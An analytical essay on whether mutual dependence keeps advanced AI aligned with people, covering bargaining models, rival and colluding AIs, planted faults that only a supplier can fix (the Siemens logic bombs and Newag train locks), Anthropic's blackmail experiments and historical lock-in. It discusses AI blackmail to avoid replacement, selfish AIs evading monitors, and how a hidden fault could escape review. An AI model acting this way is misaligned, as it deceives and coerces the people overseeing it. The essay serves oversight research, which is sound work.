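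The people who control a chokepoint may not share what they gain. Mohseni considers a case where 5% of the population controls the AI's essential supplies. This elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. When θ is only 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI's alignment to be 0.81 to stay above their own baseline. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the elite bargains better and would lose less from a conflict. With the same advantages, the rest of the population would need no alignment when θ is 0.5. But it seems realistic that the owners of chip factories would have such advantages over the factories' cleaners.

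### Assumptions and objections

Mohseni concludes that mutual need can protect people for a while but can't replace alignment. This follows from the model only if θ, δ and p all rise and γ falls as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni gives reasons to expect these changes but does not derive them. If AI progress kept creating new work that only people could do, θ might stay low and trade could keep protecting them.

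In the model, an AI that no longer needs people might even have to be almost perfectly aligned with them. If θ is 1 and p is close to 1, the alignment required is κ / (κ + m), where κ is how much the AI can produce per unit of resources and m is how much people gain from a small increase in resources at the point where they match their baseline. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, m is about 3.7. The required alignment is then 0.73 when κ is 10 and 0.996 when κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, so the trend matters more than any single value.

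That trend depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that it always finds more resources useful. An AI that wanted to run one laboratory very well might soon have all it could use. Mohseni also accepts that the required alignment could level off if resources became more productive for people as fast as for the AI. But even if supporting people took very few resources, an AI that didn't care about them would have no reason to spend even those.

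Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy inside our cells, descend from bacteria that moved into other cells. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner in such cases survives because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it found another way to do their essential job. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The horses are especially hard to reconcile with Smith's argument, because they could still pull a plough as well as before.

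Mohseni largely agrees with Barnett that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. In the model, δ would then be 0 and people would keep what they had before AI. But δ can be above 0 without a war, because people's fallback also gets worse if AIs outbid them for land and energy. An AI that always wanted more resources would have a reason to outbid them.

A legal system could also protect people after the AI stopped needing them, just as pensioners keep their savings even though younger people could overpower them. Mohseni responds that a law protects people only as long as the AI would lose enough by breaking it. If people can no longer impose that loss, another AI would have to enforce the law, and people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

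The model is therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Mohseni tested it on 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that benefited both sides without any alignment was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. As Mohseni says, these percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the settings tested. But they show that the possibility of a good deal is a poor reason to expect bargaining to produce one.

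### Rival AIs

Now suppose that several AIs, rather than one, compete to work with people, who can work with only one of them. The AIs bid until the winner gives up the full 1 − θ, which is all that people's help is worth to it. At a θ of 0.5, people get half the resources and a payoff of 0.993, far higher than any in the table. At a θ of 0.95, they get only 0.05 of the resources and a payoff of 0.393, well below their old payoff of 0.632.

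Rivals also give people a better fallback, which lowers δ. With p close to 1, reducing δ from 0.9 to 0 raises people's payoff from 0.181 to 0.632. The Pentagon benefited this way when it could move its work from Claude to other companies' models. This benefit could last longer than the bidding for people's help because it does not require the AI to need people.

But AIs that act together are not rivals. Salib and Goldstein think millions of copies of a model are best treated as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. A city that took bids from three suppliers could find that all three used the same underlying model. Barnett's critic warns that AIs from different companies might also benefit from cooperating against people.

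It may even be hard to tell how many AIs are involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI speed up their home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AIs from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can identify which one approved using that connection.

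Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. Each would have its own money and computing power, and would need a secure digital certificate to sign contracts. Since AIs need these resources to pursue their goals, the ones running a company would avoid sharing control with AIs that had different goals, and fines would give them a reason to obey the law. This would help the city tell whether two bids came from separately owned companies, but the city would also need to check which models the companies used, because their AIs could still secretly cooperate.

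Competition can also favour AIs that care less about people. Suppose a caring AI leaves 10% of its resources to people and a selfish one leaves nothing. If AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the selfish one spreads faster unless someone punishes it. If selfish AIs lose half their resources when caught, then in Mohseni's model, monitors must catch more than 20% of them for caring AIs to spread faster. This is harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Even if monitors could catch 50% of selfish AIs when every monitor was honest, selfish AIs would still take over once they made up more than 60% of the population, because too few honest monitors would be left.

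The city therefore needs rival AIs that are independent of one another, and someone other than the AIs has to punish the ones that cheat. Customers can do some of the punishing by leaving an AI that treats them badly, but only if leaving would not hurt them too much.

### Whether anyone would believe a threat to stop

In Mohseni's model, people suffer the loss δ whenever bargaining fails. If the damage happens only when the AI stops working, it matters whether the AI would really stop.

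Suppose running the grid this year is worth 10 to the AI, and it demands a favour worth another 4. The city refuses. If the AI then stops running the grid, there is a 60% chance that the city replaces it and a 40% chance that the city gives in. Stopping is therefore worth 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, while backing down is worth 10, so the threat is a bluff. The AI should carry out the threat only if the chance of being replaced is below about 29%. A good rival improves the city's fallback and also weakens the threat, because it makes replacement more likely.

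An AI that expects to be replaced anyway has less to lose. If it already faces a 70% chance of replacement this year, backing down is worth only 3, and stopping now looks better. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that punishment can't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. They want to give AIs property partly so that the AIs have something to lose. By the same logic, the deals that Redwood Research proposes for early misaligned AIs could make those AIs less willing to carry out a threat.

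A misaligned AI that threatens to stop working would also reveal that it has goals of its own, and its owner would then want to replace it even if the city gave in. A company can make the same threat much more safely, because businesses often demand better terms and customers don't treat this as proof of a plot. The company may even accept losing one contract to convince its other customers that it is serious. Open threats to stop are therefore more plausible from AI companies than from misaligned AIs.

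The same test applies to people's threats. If switching off the AI would black out the city for months, the AI has good reason to doubt that the council would do it. In the model, δ and γ are separate numbers, but in practice a high δ can make γ much smaller, because people don't dare to impose the cost. A standby crew therefore reduces the damage from a break and also makes the city's threat to switch off the AI believable.

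Salib and Goldstein suggest building a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this might hurt AIs badly but people only modestly, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. That seems right today, but it would be much less true if hospitals and power grids couldn't run without AI. The system would then need to work without waiting for people to accept the damage, or people would have to keep enough old equipment to live through it.

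An AI wouldn't need to make a believable threat if the damage came without any action on its part. Suppose the city's relays began to fail on their own and only the AI knew how to repair them. It could report that the repair was difficult and wait for the city to make an offer, without announcing a strike or switching anything off.

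## Whether an AI can create a problem that only it can solve

To profit from failing relays, an AI would need a fault that nobody traced to it and that nobody else could repair. Either condition is possible on its own, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet.

### Why a hidden fault is hard to keep exclusive

A reviewer who checks the relay software before anything goes wrong has to look for a mistake that could be anywhere and may not exist. After a failure, an investigator knows which relay tripped, when, and under what load. She can replay those conditions and compare the relays that failed with the ones that didn't. So a fault that every reviewer missed for five years might take an afternoon to find once it causes a failure. The city might not even need to find it first. If last year's settings still work, an engineer can load them and look for the cause later.

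The AI could make repairs harder by writing software so tangled that any change breaks something else. But reviewers would notice the tangle immediately, even if they never found the fault, and could reject the code as unreadable. It is hard to hide a fault that no other engineer can repair, because a hidden fault has to look ordinary and making one that only the AI can repair usually requires unusual code.

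When outsiders repeatedly fail to repair one supplier's systems, that is also evidence that the supplier may be planting faults. Suppose one supplier in a thousand plants faults, and outside engineers fail to fix 10% of genuine breakdowns but 90% of planted ones. If outsiders fail three times in a row on one supplier's systems, the chance that this supplier is planting faults rises from 0.1% to about 42%. Now suppose the systems are so hard to understand that outsiders fail to fix half of genuine breakdowns. Three failures then raise the chance only to about 0.6%. (Both figures treat the breakdowns as independent, which overstates how much the third failure adds.) A saboteur is therefore much harder to detect in a field where people already expect outside repairs to fail.

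The supplier also can't charge more for a repair than it would cost the city to replace the relays, including losses from the blackouts in the meantime.

### The Siemens spreadsheets

For about two years, David Tinley, a contract programmer in Pennsylvania, secretly created spreadsheet faults that his client then asked him to fix. According to The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting ‘logic bomb’ in spreadsheet software* (2019), he had worked for the Siemens office in Monroeville for about ten years and had built automated spreadsheets that the office used to manage orders for electrical equipment. From about 2014 he added logic bombs, code that lies dormant until a condition is met and then does damage. His were set to go off after a certain date. When the spreadsheets malfunctioned, Siemens called him in, not knowing the cause. He got them working again by setting a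 later date, after which they would fail again.

Reports differ on how often Tinley's logic bombs went off. Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in 'logic bomb' case*, says about every three months, while The Next Web says every couple of years. Three months fits better, since the scheme lasted two years and brought Tinley back repeatedly.

It ended in May 2016, when the spreadsheets broke while he was out of town. Siemens' own staff had to make the repair, so he gave them the administrator password, and they found the code.

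Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, which carries up to ten years in prison. That December, a federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release and fined him $7,500, according to *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019). He also paid Siemens $42,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs* describes this as repayment for his repair work, but according to Signorini it covered a full review of the company's systems, which matches what prosecutors said about the cost of the investigation. It is less clear how much he earned from the repairs.

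Tinley's lawyers denied that he had done it for money. They said he wanted to protect a program he regarded as his own, and that the code was meant to display messages when Siemens employees used the spreadsheets incorrectly. *After Delay, Pa. Programmer Pleads To Siemens Sabotage* (Santoni, 2019) reports that the court had to halt an earlier plea hearing in June over whether his motive should count at all. So the conviction establishes that Tinley caused the damage on purpose, but not that he did it to be needed. Moving the date instead of deleting the check looks bad for him, although a programmer worried about unlicensed copying might also use an expiry date.

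A password protected Tinley's scheme. His repairs took no special skill, and Siemens's IT staff could have made them if they had been able to see the code. The breakdowns were presumably also small enough that calling Tinley was less trouble than investigating him. The scheme ended the first time somebody else opened the file.

### The Newag trains

A much larger dispute in Poland concerns trains that stopped working after someone other than their manufacturer serviced them. Newag makes the Impuls, an electric train used by several Polish railways. The regional railway of Lower Silesia sent some of its Impuls trains to SPS, an independent workshop, for maintenance, and in 2022 they would not start again. According to RailTarget, SPS tried to tow one of the disabled trains with a working Impuls, but the working train stopped as soon as the two were coupled. Another Impuls failed in a similar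 way at a workshop in Szczecin.

Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. The railway had to change its timetable, and SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day. According to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023), an employee searched online for Polish hackers and found a group called Dragon Sector.

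Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and reported that it contained deliberate locks. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an article for the Polish outlet OKO.press, some trains locked after standing still for more than 21 days, as they might during a long overhaul, and others locked when their GPS position fell inside areas that covered independent workshops. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* adds that some trains failed after travelling a million kilometres. Poland's national computer emergency team judged Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy.

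One train, numbered 31WE-015, locks itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. A careless date check would produce the gap between the two periods if it required the month to be at least 11 and, separately, the day to be at least 21.

Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing a few stored settings, which the controllers keep in a different kind of memory from the program. That would not work on 31WE-015, whose lock depends on the calendar. Unlocking it would require changing the program, and the law requires a new version to be certified before the train can run on public tracks. So the researchers left the lock in place, even though they knew exactly what was wrong with the train and when it would next stop.

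Newag strongly denies installing any locks. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, and in April 2024 its spokesman said that the company's source code contained no locking function. In its lawsuit against SPS and Dragon Sector, however, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. As Woźniak points out, that makes it hard to blame the researchers for the locks.

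The admission helps Newag with a different argument. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a form people can read) to correct errors. Newag argues that Dragon Sector changed only settings and so corrected no error. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who fixed a car by tightening one screw never needed to understand the engine. Newag also argues in *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) that only an authorised holder of the software may decompile it, and that the railway never bought a licence for the control software.

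The civil case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) describes the claims as defamation and gross copyright infringement. Newag is asking for almost 6 million złoty, about €1.4 million. The judge refused its request to hold the trial in private, and there seems to be no judgment yet.

The Polish National Prosecutor (2024) told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether somebody had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. In a February 2025 letter, the justice ministry said that the investigation was still open and that one of its main aims was to find out who had introduced the restricting mechanisms (Myrcha, 2025). No court has yet decided who wrote the code.

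If Dragon Sector is right, the locks had one great advantage over Tinley's dates because they made somebody else look guilty. A train that dies in a rival's workshop suggests that the rival is incompetent, especially if the manufacturer's technicians can then revive it. When asked how they did so, Newag told Woźniak that they had restored "integrity" through diagnostics, verification and validation. But the locks hurt the business with the strongest reason to investigate, and cost it money every day. They also affected only one kind of train. A director at the railway Koleje Mazowieckie told a parliamentary meeting that it ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only in this one.

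Both schemes were eventually exposed, which is encouraging, but schemes that nobody exposed don't appear in court records. Siemens and the Polish railways also put up with unexplained breakdowns for a year or more before anybody read the code. Once somebody did, the faults turned out to be simple. An AI could probably write a subtler fault, and it would not be away when the fault needed fixing.

An AI supplier with many customers would find it harder to hide planted faults than Tinley did, since he had only one customer. If the same model maintained the grids of fifty cities and put the same fault in each, the other forty-nine would know to look for it after the first failure. If it planted a different fault in each city, it would have to get fifty faults past fifty sets of reviewers, and if anyone found one, every council would check everything the model had written.

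### Whether other people can maintain AI-written code

A planted fault would stand out less if ordinary AI-written software were already hard for outsiders to repair. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested for this difficulty in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who had to extend it without AI.

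In the first phase, developers who used AI finished in about 31% less time at the median than those who did not. In the second phase, other developers took about as long to change the code they inherited whether or not AI had helped to write it, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. If that holds more widely, outside engineers should be able to fix most accidental breakdowns, and a system that only its supplier could repair would soon look suspicious.

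The finding in *Echoes of AI* may not hold for the systems that matter most here. The developers in the study's first phase were working on one feature and could reject anything they did not understand, whereas an AI agent could write and run an entire control system while nobody reads the code. *Echoes of AI* calls for further experiments on agents and describes itself as possibly one of the last studies able to recruit many developers whom AI assistants had not yet fundamentally changed. Code written by an honest assistant is also weak evidence about code that an AI has deliberately made obscure.

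The experiment suggests a cheap precaution. A city could regularly give a random piece of its AI's work to an outside engineer and time how long she took to change it. If these times rose, that would be a warning, whether the AI was making its work hard to change deliberately or through carelessness.

### The blackmail experiments

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, reports the best-known evidence that an AI might use leverage to avoid replacement. In its experiments, researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

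Models from every major provider blackmailed the executive at least sometimes. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates are high, but the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself and had put the compromising information where it was hard to miss. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. All these models date from the first half of 2025, so the rates should not be taken to describe current models.

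The experiments show that a model can be willing to harm somebody to keep its place, at least in a staged emergency, without being told to. They show much less about whether a model could make itself necessary. The models found their leverage in an inbox and used it within minutes, and a blackmail victim has to know who is threatening him and why. To plant a fault that only it could fix, a model would have to act long before it was in danger and then keep quiet about its role when the fault took effect.

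Anthropic's post on its blackmail experiments, reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), acknowledges that the scenario involved an imminent action and says that one could imagine "longer-horizon, preventive misaligned behaviors" against a threat that had not yet arrived. An AI that planted a fault in year one to gain leverage over a contract renewal in year ten would be an example, but the experiments did not test for this.

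Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it knew of no case in which a model deployed in the real world, its own or another company's, had behaved like this, but that covers only what companies had noticed. None of Williams and colleagues' chatbots broke something in order to be asked to repair it. The documented examples are of people doing this, and in the clearest one, Tinley's, the motive is still in dispute.

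### What a rival AI could repair

An AI could be the only one able to make a repair because it knows something others don't, because it works faster, because people have lost the skill, or because nobody else is allowed to look. Tinley relied on the last reason. Having a second AI available affects all four, but by very different amounts.

Secret knowledge is the most fragile basis for an exclusive repair. If the fault is in the relay software and another company's AI can read that software, the rival has all the information it needs to repair the fault. The supplier's AI could encrypt part of the program and keep the key, which might stop even the most capable rival. But the fault would then no longer be hidden, because reviewers would find the encrypted block in the city's grid software and could refuse to install it.

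Neural networks are a harder case because nobody can yet read one as reliably as ordinary code. If the part that fails is a network the AI has trained, a rival might be unable to identify what is wrong with it. The rival could still train a replacement if the city had kept the data.

Speed is a more plausible source of leverage, though the advantage shrinks over time. Suppose failing relays cost the city $2 million a week, the supplier's AI can repair them almost at once, and anybody else would first need five weeks to understand the system. The supplier's help is then worth about $10 million, and under Nash's solution it could charge $5 million. If a rival AI needs only one week, the fee falls to $1 million. Having studied the system once, the rival could also respond faster to the next breakdown, so the supplier could charge even less for that repair. Speed gives the most leverage when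 people are dying while they wait, as in the Sable story, and when the emergency is the first of its kind.

A rival AI can also partly make up for lost human skill. A city that has no engineers left can ask it to do the work. But if the rival reports that the first AI planted a fault, and the first AI replies that the proposed repair will burn out the transformers, the council has nobody who can tell which is right. Testing the repair on a spare relay would expose one that fails at once but not one designed to fail in five years. The council also cannot be sure that the rival is not creating a dependence of its own. A few engineers who can follow the argument would help, even if they could no longer run the grid.

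The remaining obstacle is control of access, which a rival cannot overcome, however intelligent it is, if it never gets to see the system. The supplier can run its software on its own computers, withhold the source code, or sell a licence that forbids taking the program apart. Dragon Sector had the skill to find the locks, but its members are in court over whether they were allowed to look for them. Certification rules can unintentionally have a similar effect, as they did for 31WE-015.

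Access is the thing an AI is least likely to control itself among those that could make it the only one able to fix a problem, because licences and server passwords normally belong to the company that sells the AI.

Access is also unusual because the city can settle it before it depends on anyone. Woźniak recommends that, for anything they buy with public money, public bodies insist on full documentation, source code and a licence that lets outside contractors modify the software.

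## What historical cases of dependence and lock-in show

Indian princes, German factory owners and Peruvian cotton growers all depended on something they later wanted to give up. Their situations had little in common, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each: whether anybody intended the dependence, how long it took to build, what the stronger side gained, how the weaker side tried to leave, and what it lost by leaving.

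### The East India Company's subsidiary alliances

From the 1760s the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, supplied troops to protect Indian rulers, who paid for the troops' upkeep. Historians call these deals subsidiary alliances. Sethi (2025), in *Subsidiary Alliance*, credits the idea to Joseph François Dupleix, who governed France's Indian trading posts in the 1740s. Lord Wellesley, the British governor-general, gave it its final form about fifty years later.

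The northern state of Awadh had an early version of this arrangement. The East India Company defeated Awadh in 1764, and the next year its ruler, the nawab, agreed to pay the Company to defend his frontiers. A treaty of 1768 limited the size of his own army. He and his successors fell further behind on the payments, partly because of their own extravagance and corrupt tax collectors. Vajiram and Ravi's *Subsidiary Alliance, Features, Accepted States, Impacts* describes how Wellesley made a general policy of demanding land for the upkeep of the troops. He took about half of Awadh in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856.

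Even a small shortfall can produce this result. Suppose a state collects 100 a year in taxes and spends 105, including the cost of the Company's troops. If it borrows the missing 5 every year at 20% interest, it will owe about 130 after ten years, which is more than a year's taxes. It might clear the debt by handing over a third of its land, but it would then have a third less income to raise its own army.

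The Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad in southern India, at first had an alternative to the East India Company for military protection. After the neighbouring Marathas defeated him in 1795 while the Company stayed neutral, he relied on a force of about 14,000 men under French officers. Wellesley's treaty of 1798 required him to dismiss this force, and that October the Company's troops surrounded and disarmed it, leaving the Company as the only power that could protect him.

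In 1812 the British set up another force, the Hyderabad Contingent, entirely at the Nizam's expense. Indian Culture's *Economic crisis of the Nizams* describes how he borrowed from a private bank, William Palmer & Co., at extremely high interest to pay for it. The bank collapsed, and Hyderabad stayed in debt to the British even though the Nizam put in his own fortune. In 1853 he handed over Berar, a province gained half a century earlier by fighting on the British side, to cover the debt and the Contingent's costs.

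By Wellesley's time, at least, the British intended the dependence. In 1804 his government told its representative in Hyderabad that the aim of these alliances was to make the Indian states too dependent to join forces against Britain. Leaving was ruinous for Baji Rao II, the most senior Maratha ruler. He accepted the Company's troops in 1802, attacked the British in 1817 and lost his entire state the following year.

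Of the six cases, this is the closest match to an AI whose solutions create the next crisis. The troops did protect the rulers, but paying for them caused a new problem, and each attempt to solve it made the ruler more dependent on the Company. However, the rulers could read the treaties, so they had no hidden fault to discover. Many signed because they feared their neighbours more, and an Indian prince in 1798 would have needed another army to do without the Company.

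### Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe

In the 1930s Germany greatly increased its trade with Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece. Albert Hirschman used this trade as his main example in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book got little attention at first, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, but it has become influential now that governments openly use trade to pressure other countries.

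Hirschman distinguished two ways trade can make a country powerful. Trade can supply useful goods, such as oil for an army, which he called the supply effect. It can also make other countries afraid of losing it, which he called the influence effect. The influence effect depends on how much the other country gains from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how strongly local businesses would fight to keep it.

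Two countries can depend very unequally on the trade between them. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but this trade made up only 1% to 2% of Germany's total. If it had stopped, Germany would have had to replace a small share of its imports, such as tobacco, while Bulgaria would have lost more than half its foreign market.

Hirschman argued that a country that wanted influence should trade with small, poor partners and buy things they would struggle to sell elsewhere. Germany often paid more than the world price for farm products, so the farmers and merchants who sold them had good reason to defend the relationship. It also paid through special accounts. A Bulgarian tobacco merchant received Bulgarian money from his own central bank, and the bank received a credit in Berlin that it could spend only on German goods. As Bulgaria sold more to Germany,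 it had to buy more German goods to get paid.

Later researchers have questioned how much of this Nazi policy caused. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined secret German records of foreign-exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe already depended on Germany, partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. After Ritschl's adjustments, the region's trade looked much as it had in 1913. Hirschman's figures also show that an unusually large share of Germany's trade was with small countries in 1925, eight years before Hitler came to power.

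The trade may also have given Germany less influence than Hirschman's theory suggests. Romania did side with Germany in 1940, but only after Germany had defeated Romania's ally France and the Soviet Union had seized some Romanian territory. Yugoslavia also traded heavily with Germany, and its government agreed to join the Axis in March 1941. Two days later, army officers overthrew that government, and Germany invaded in April. If trade had given Germany as much control as the theory suggests, it should not have needed to invade.

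None of the five countries found it easy to move their trade away from Germany. Britain and France, the obvious alternative buyers, already imported similar farm products from their colonies. Ritschl's evidence weakens the claim that Germany deliberately created this dependence, but it doesn't contradict Hirschman's account of why Bulgaria would have suffered without German trade.

### Russian gas in Europe

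Between 2010 and 2021, Russia supplied 35–45% of the EU's gas, according to ACER (2026), the EU agency that brings together national energy regulators. European companies signed long contracts because the gas was cheap and the pipelines already existed. Russia wanted the income, but it also used the trade for political ends, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026). The preamble says the state-controlled exporter Gazprom cut deliveries and made supplies depend on concessions such as joining Russian pipeline projects. The EU was a party to these disputes, so its account is not neutral.

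Russia had interrupted gas supplies several times before 2022. In January 2009 it stopped all gas travelling through Ukraine, which affected 18 EU countries. Some received none for nearly 14 days, and schools and factories had to turn off their heating. Further cuts followed in 2014. Yet ECFR's *Avoiding gas panic* notes that Russia still provided almost 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021, at the top of its usual range.

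Some countries did improve their fallback in those years without buying much less Russian gas. Lithuania ordered a floating terminal to import liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship from other suppliers. In 2014, months before the terminal opened, Gazprom cut Lithuania's price by about a fifth. Bargaining theory predicts this, since the terminal gave Lithuania an alternative even before it delivered any gas.

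After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it cut gas deliveries far more severely than before, and European gas prices rose to as much as eight times their earlier average. A supplier can profit from such cuts for a while, because selling 80% less gas at eight times the price brings in 1.6 times as much revenue. Not all of Russia's contracts followed the market price that closely, but the EU says that Russia made record profits. The cuts did not get European governments to abandon Ukraine.

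Europe adjusted faster than many people had expected. By September 2023, Russian pipeline gas had fallen to about 8% of the EU's supply, and Russian LNG made up another 5–6%. In Germany, some economists and industrialists had predicted economic collapse. According to Brookings' summary of *The Power of Substitution*, a paper by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, German gas consumption fell by 20% after Russia cut the country off in the summer of 2022, while the economy shrank by 0.5% in the last quarter of that year and 0.1% in the next. The three economists call the direct costs "moderate and manageable". They were judging their own forecast, since they had predicted roughly this outcome in 2022, but the recession was small compared with the warnings.

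The EU still got 14–15% of its gas imports from Russia in 2025–2026. In the first five months of 2026, pipeline imports from Russia rose by 7% and LNG imports by 11% compared with a year earlier. ACER thinks buyers were probably bringing deliveries forward before a new EU law took effect, and looking for any gas they could get after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The law bans Russian LNG from 1 January 2027 and pipeline gas from 30 September 2027, with a possible extension of about a month. Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €8.7 billion as import ban looms* (2026) puts the cost of this year's Arctic LNG up to November at €8.7 billion.

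Much of the replacement gas comes from the United States, whose deliveries grew from about 21 billion cubic metres in 2021 to almost 83 billion in 2025. Piria, Szulecki and Lentschig (2026) found in *Europe's diversification paradox* that Europe's gas imports have become steadily less diverse since late 2022. They count Norwegian gas as domestic, so their percentages are higher than ACER's.

| Europe's gas imports, excluding Norwegian gas | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
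|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 40% |
| Russia | 18% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 45% | 40% |

By moving away from Russian gas, Europe has given the United States some of the leverage that Russia had. A country that bought all its gas from the United States would count as fully diversified under the new EU law, because the law's only test is whether the gas is Russian. In April 2026 the American ambassador to the EU warned of a "long, cold and costly winter" if Europe did not weaken its rules on methane emissions. In July the European Commission suspended the penalties for breaking those rules until 2029, and within weeks the ambassador was asking for more. Piria and colleagues see this as a sign of growing pressure. ECFR is less worried because Europe still depends on the United States much less than it used to depend on Russia.

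### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities for products such as magnets, electric cars and missiles. By 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. The Chinese government had encouraged the industry for decades, but China's mines also won customers simply by being cheap, partly because they could pollute more than mines in other countries.

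In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the boat's captain. Traders soon reported that Chinese rare earths were no longer reaching Japan. China denied imposing an embargo, and researchers still disagree about whether it did, since it had already reduced its export quotas for all countries that summer. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports. If there was an embargo, it may have helped to free him, but China was also pressuring Japan in several other ways.

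The longer-term result was bad for China. Some prices rose about tenfold by mid-2011, so manufacturers used less and investors put money into mines elsewhere. Japan supported the Australian producer Lynas and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to around 60% over the next decade or so. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and abolished its quotas in 2015. By then prices had collapsed, which bankrupted Molycorp, the main American producer. Customers who had wanted an alternative were unwilling to keep paying for one once Chinese rare earths were cheap again.

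The next episode went better for China. In April 2025, as the United States imposed very high tariffs on it, China introduced export controls on certain rare earths, and some carmakers soon had to halt production. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China greatly widened the controls that October, then suspended part of them in a deal between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In return, the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10% and postponed a rule restricting exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China made other concessions too, but its controls had clearly improved its bargaining position.

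China has kept the threat in reserve since then. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiates a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). A separate suspension for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite will now last until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). American companies can buy these materials for now, but they cannot plan far ahead.

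The results differed partly because other countries opened mines after 2010 but did much less to expand refining. In 2025 China still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths and made most of the strongest magnets. Australian ore doesn't help a car factory that needs a magnet next week. China also applied pressure differently in the two episodes. Its quotas affected every foreign buyer, whereas the licences it now requires allow it to approve one customer's order and delay another's.

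The United States is also trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that cheap Chinese supplies could not ruin it as they had ruined Molycorp. We don't know yet whether this will work. Building enough refineries and magnet factories will take years, and until then China may be able to threaten to cut off supplies again.

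### The pesticide treadmill

Farmers can become dependent on pesticides without anyone intending it. A spray kills most of the insects in a field, but the few that can survive it have more offspring, so the next generation is harder to kill. The spray may also kill the spiders and wasps that used to eat the pests. The farmer then has to spray more often or buy a stronger product, which starts the cycle again.

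This process is easy to miss at first. Suppose one insect in a million is resistant. Each spraying kills 90% of the ordinary insects and none of the resistant ones, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects grows tenfold each time. After four sprayings, only about 1% of the insects are resistant, and the farmer has probably noticed nothing. After six, half are resistant, and after seven, about 91% are. The spray seems to fail suddenly, although the ratio has been growing at the same rate all along.

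In the Cañete valley in Peru, cotton growers began using DDT and similar chemicals in about 1949. According to the agronomist Teodoro Boza Barducci, yields rose from about 490 kilograms a hectare in 1950 to about 730 in 1954. But the insects became resistant, new pests appeared, and growers who had sprayed every week or two ended up spraying every three days. In 1956 yields fell to about 330 kilograms, well below the 1950 level.

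The growers then largely gave up the new chemicals, went back to older ones and brought in insects that ate the pests. Yields recovered within a couple of years. Switching back was easy because beneficial insects could return and the growers still knew how to farm without DDT. It also helped that they switched together, because a grower who stopped spraying while his neighbours continued might have got their resistant pests without getting any of the predators back.

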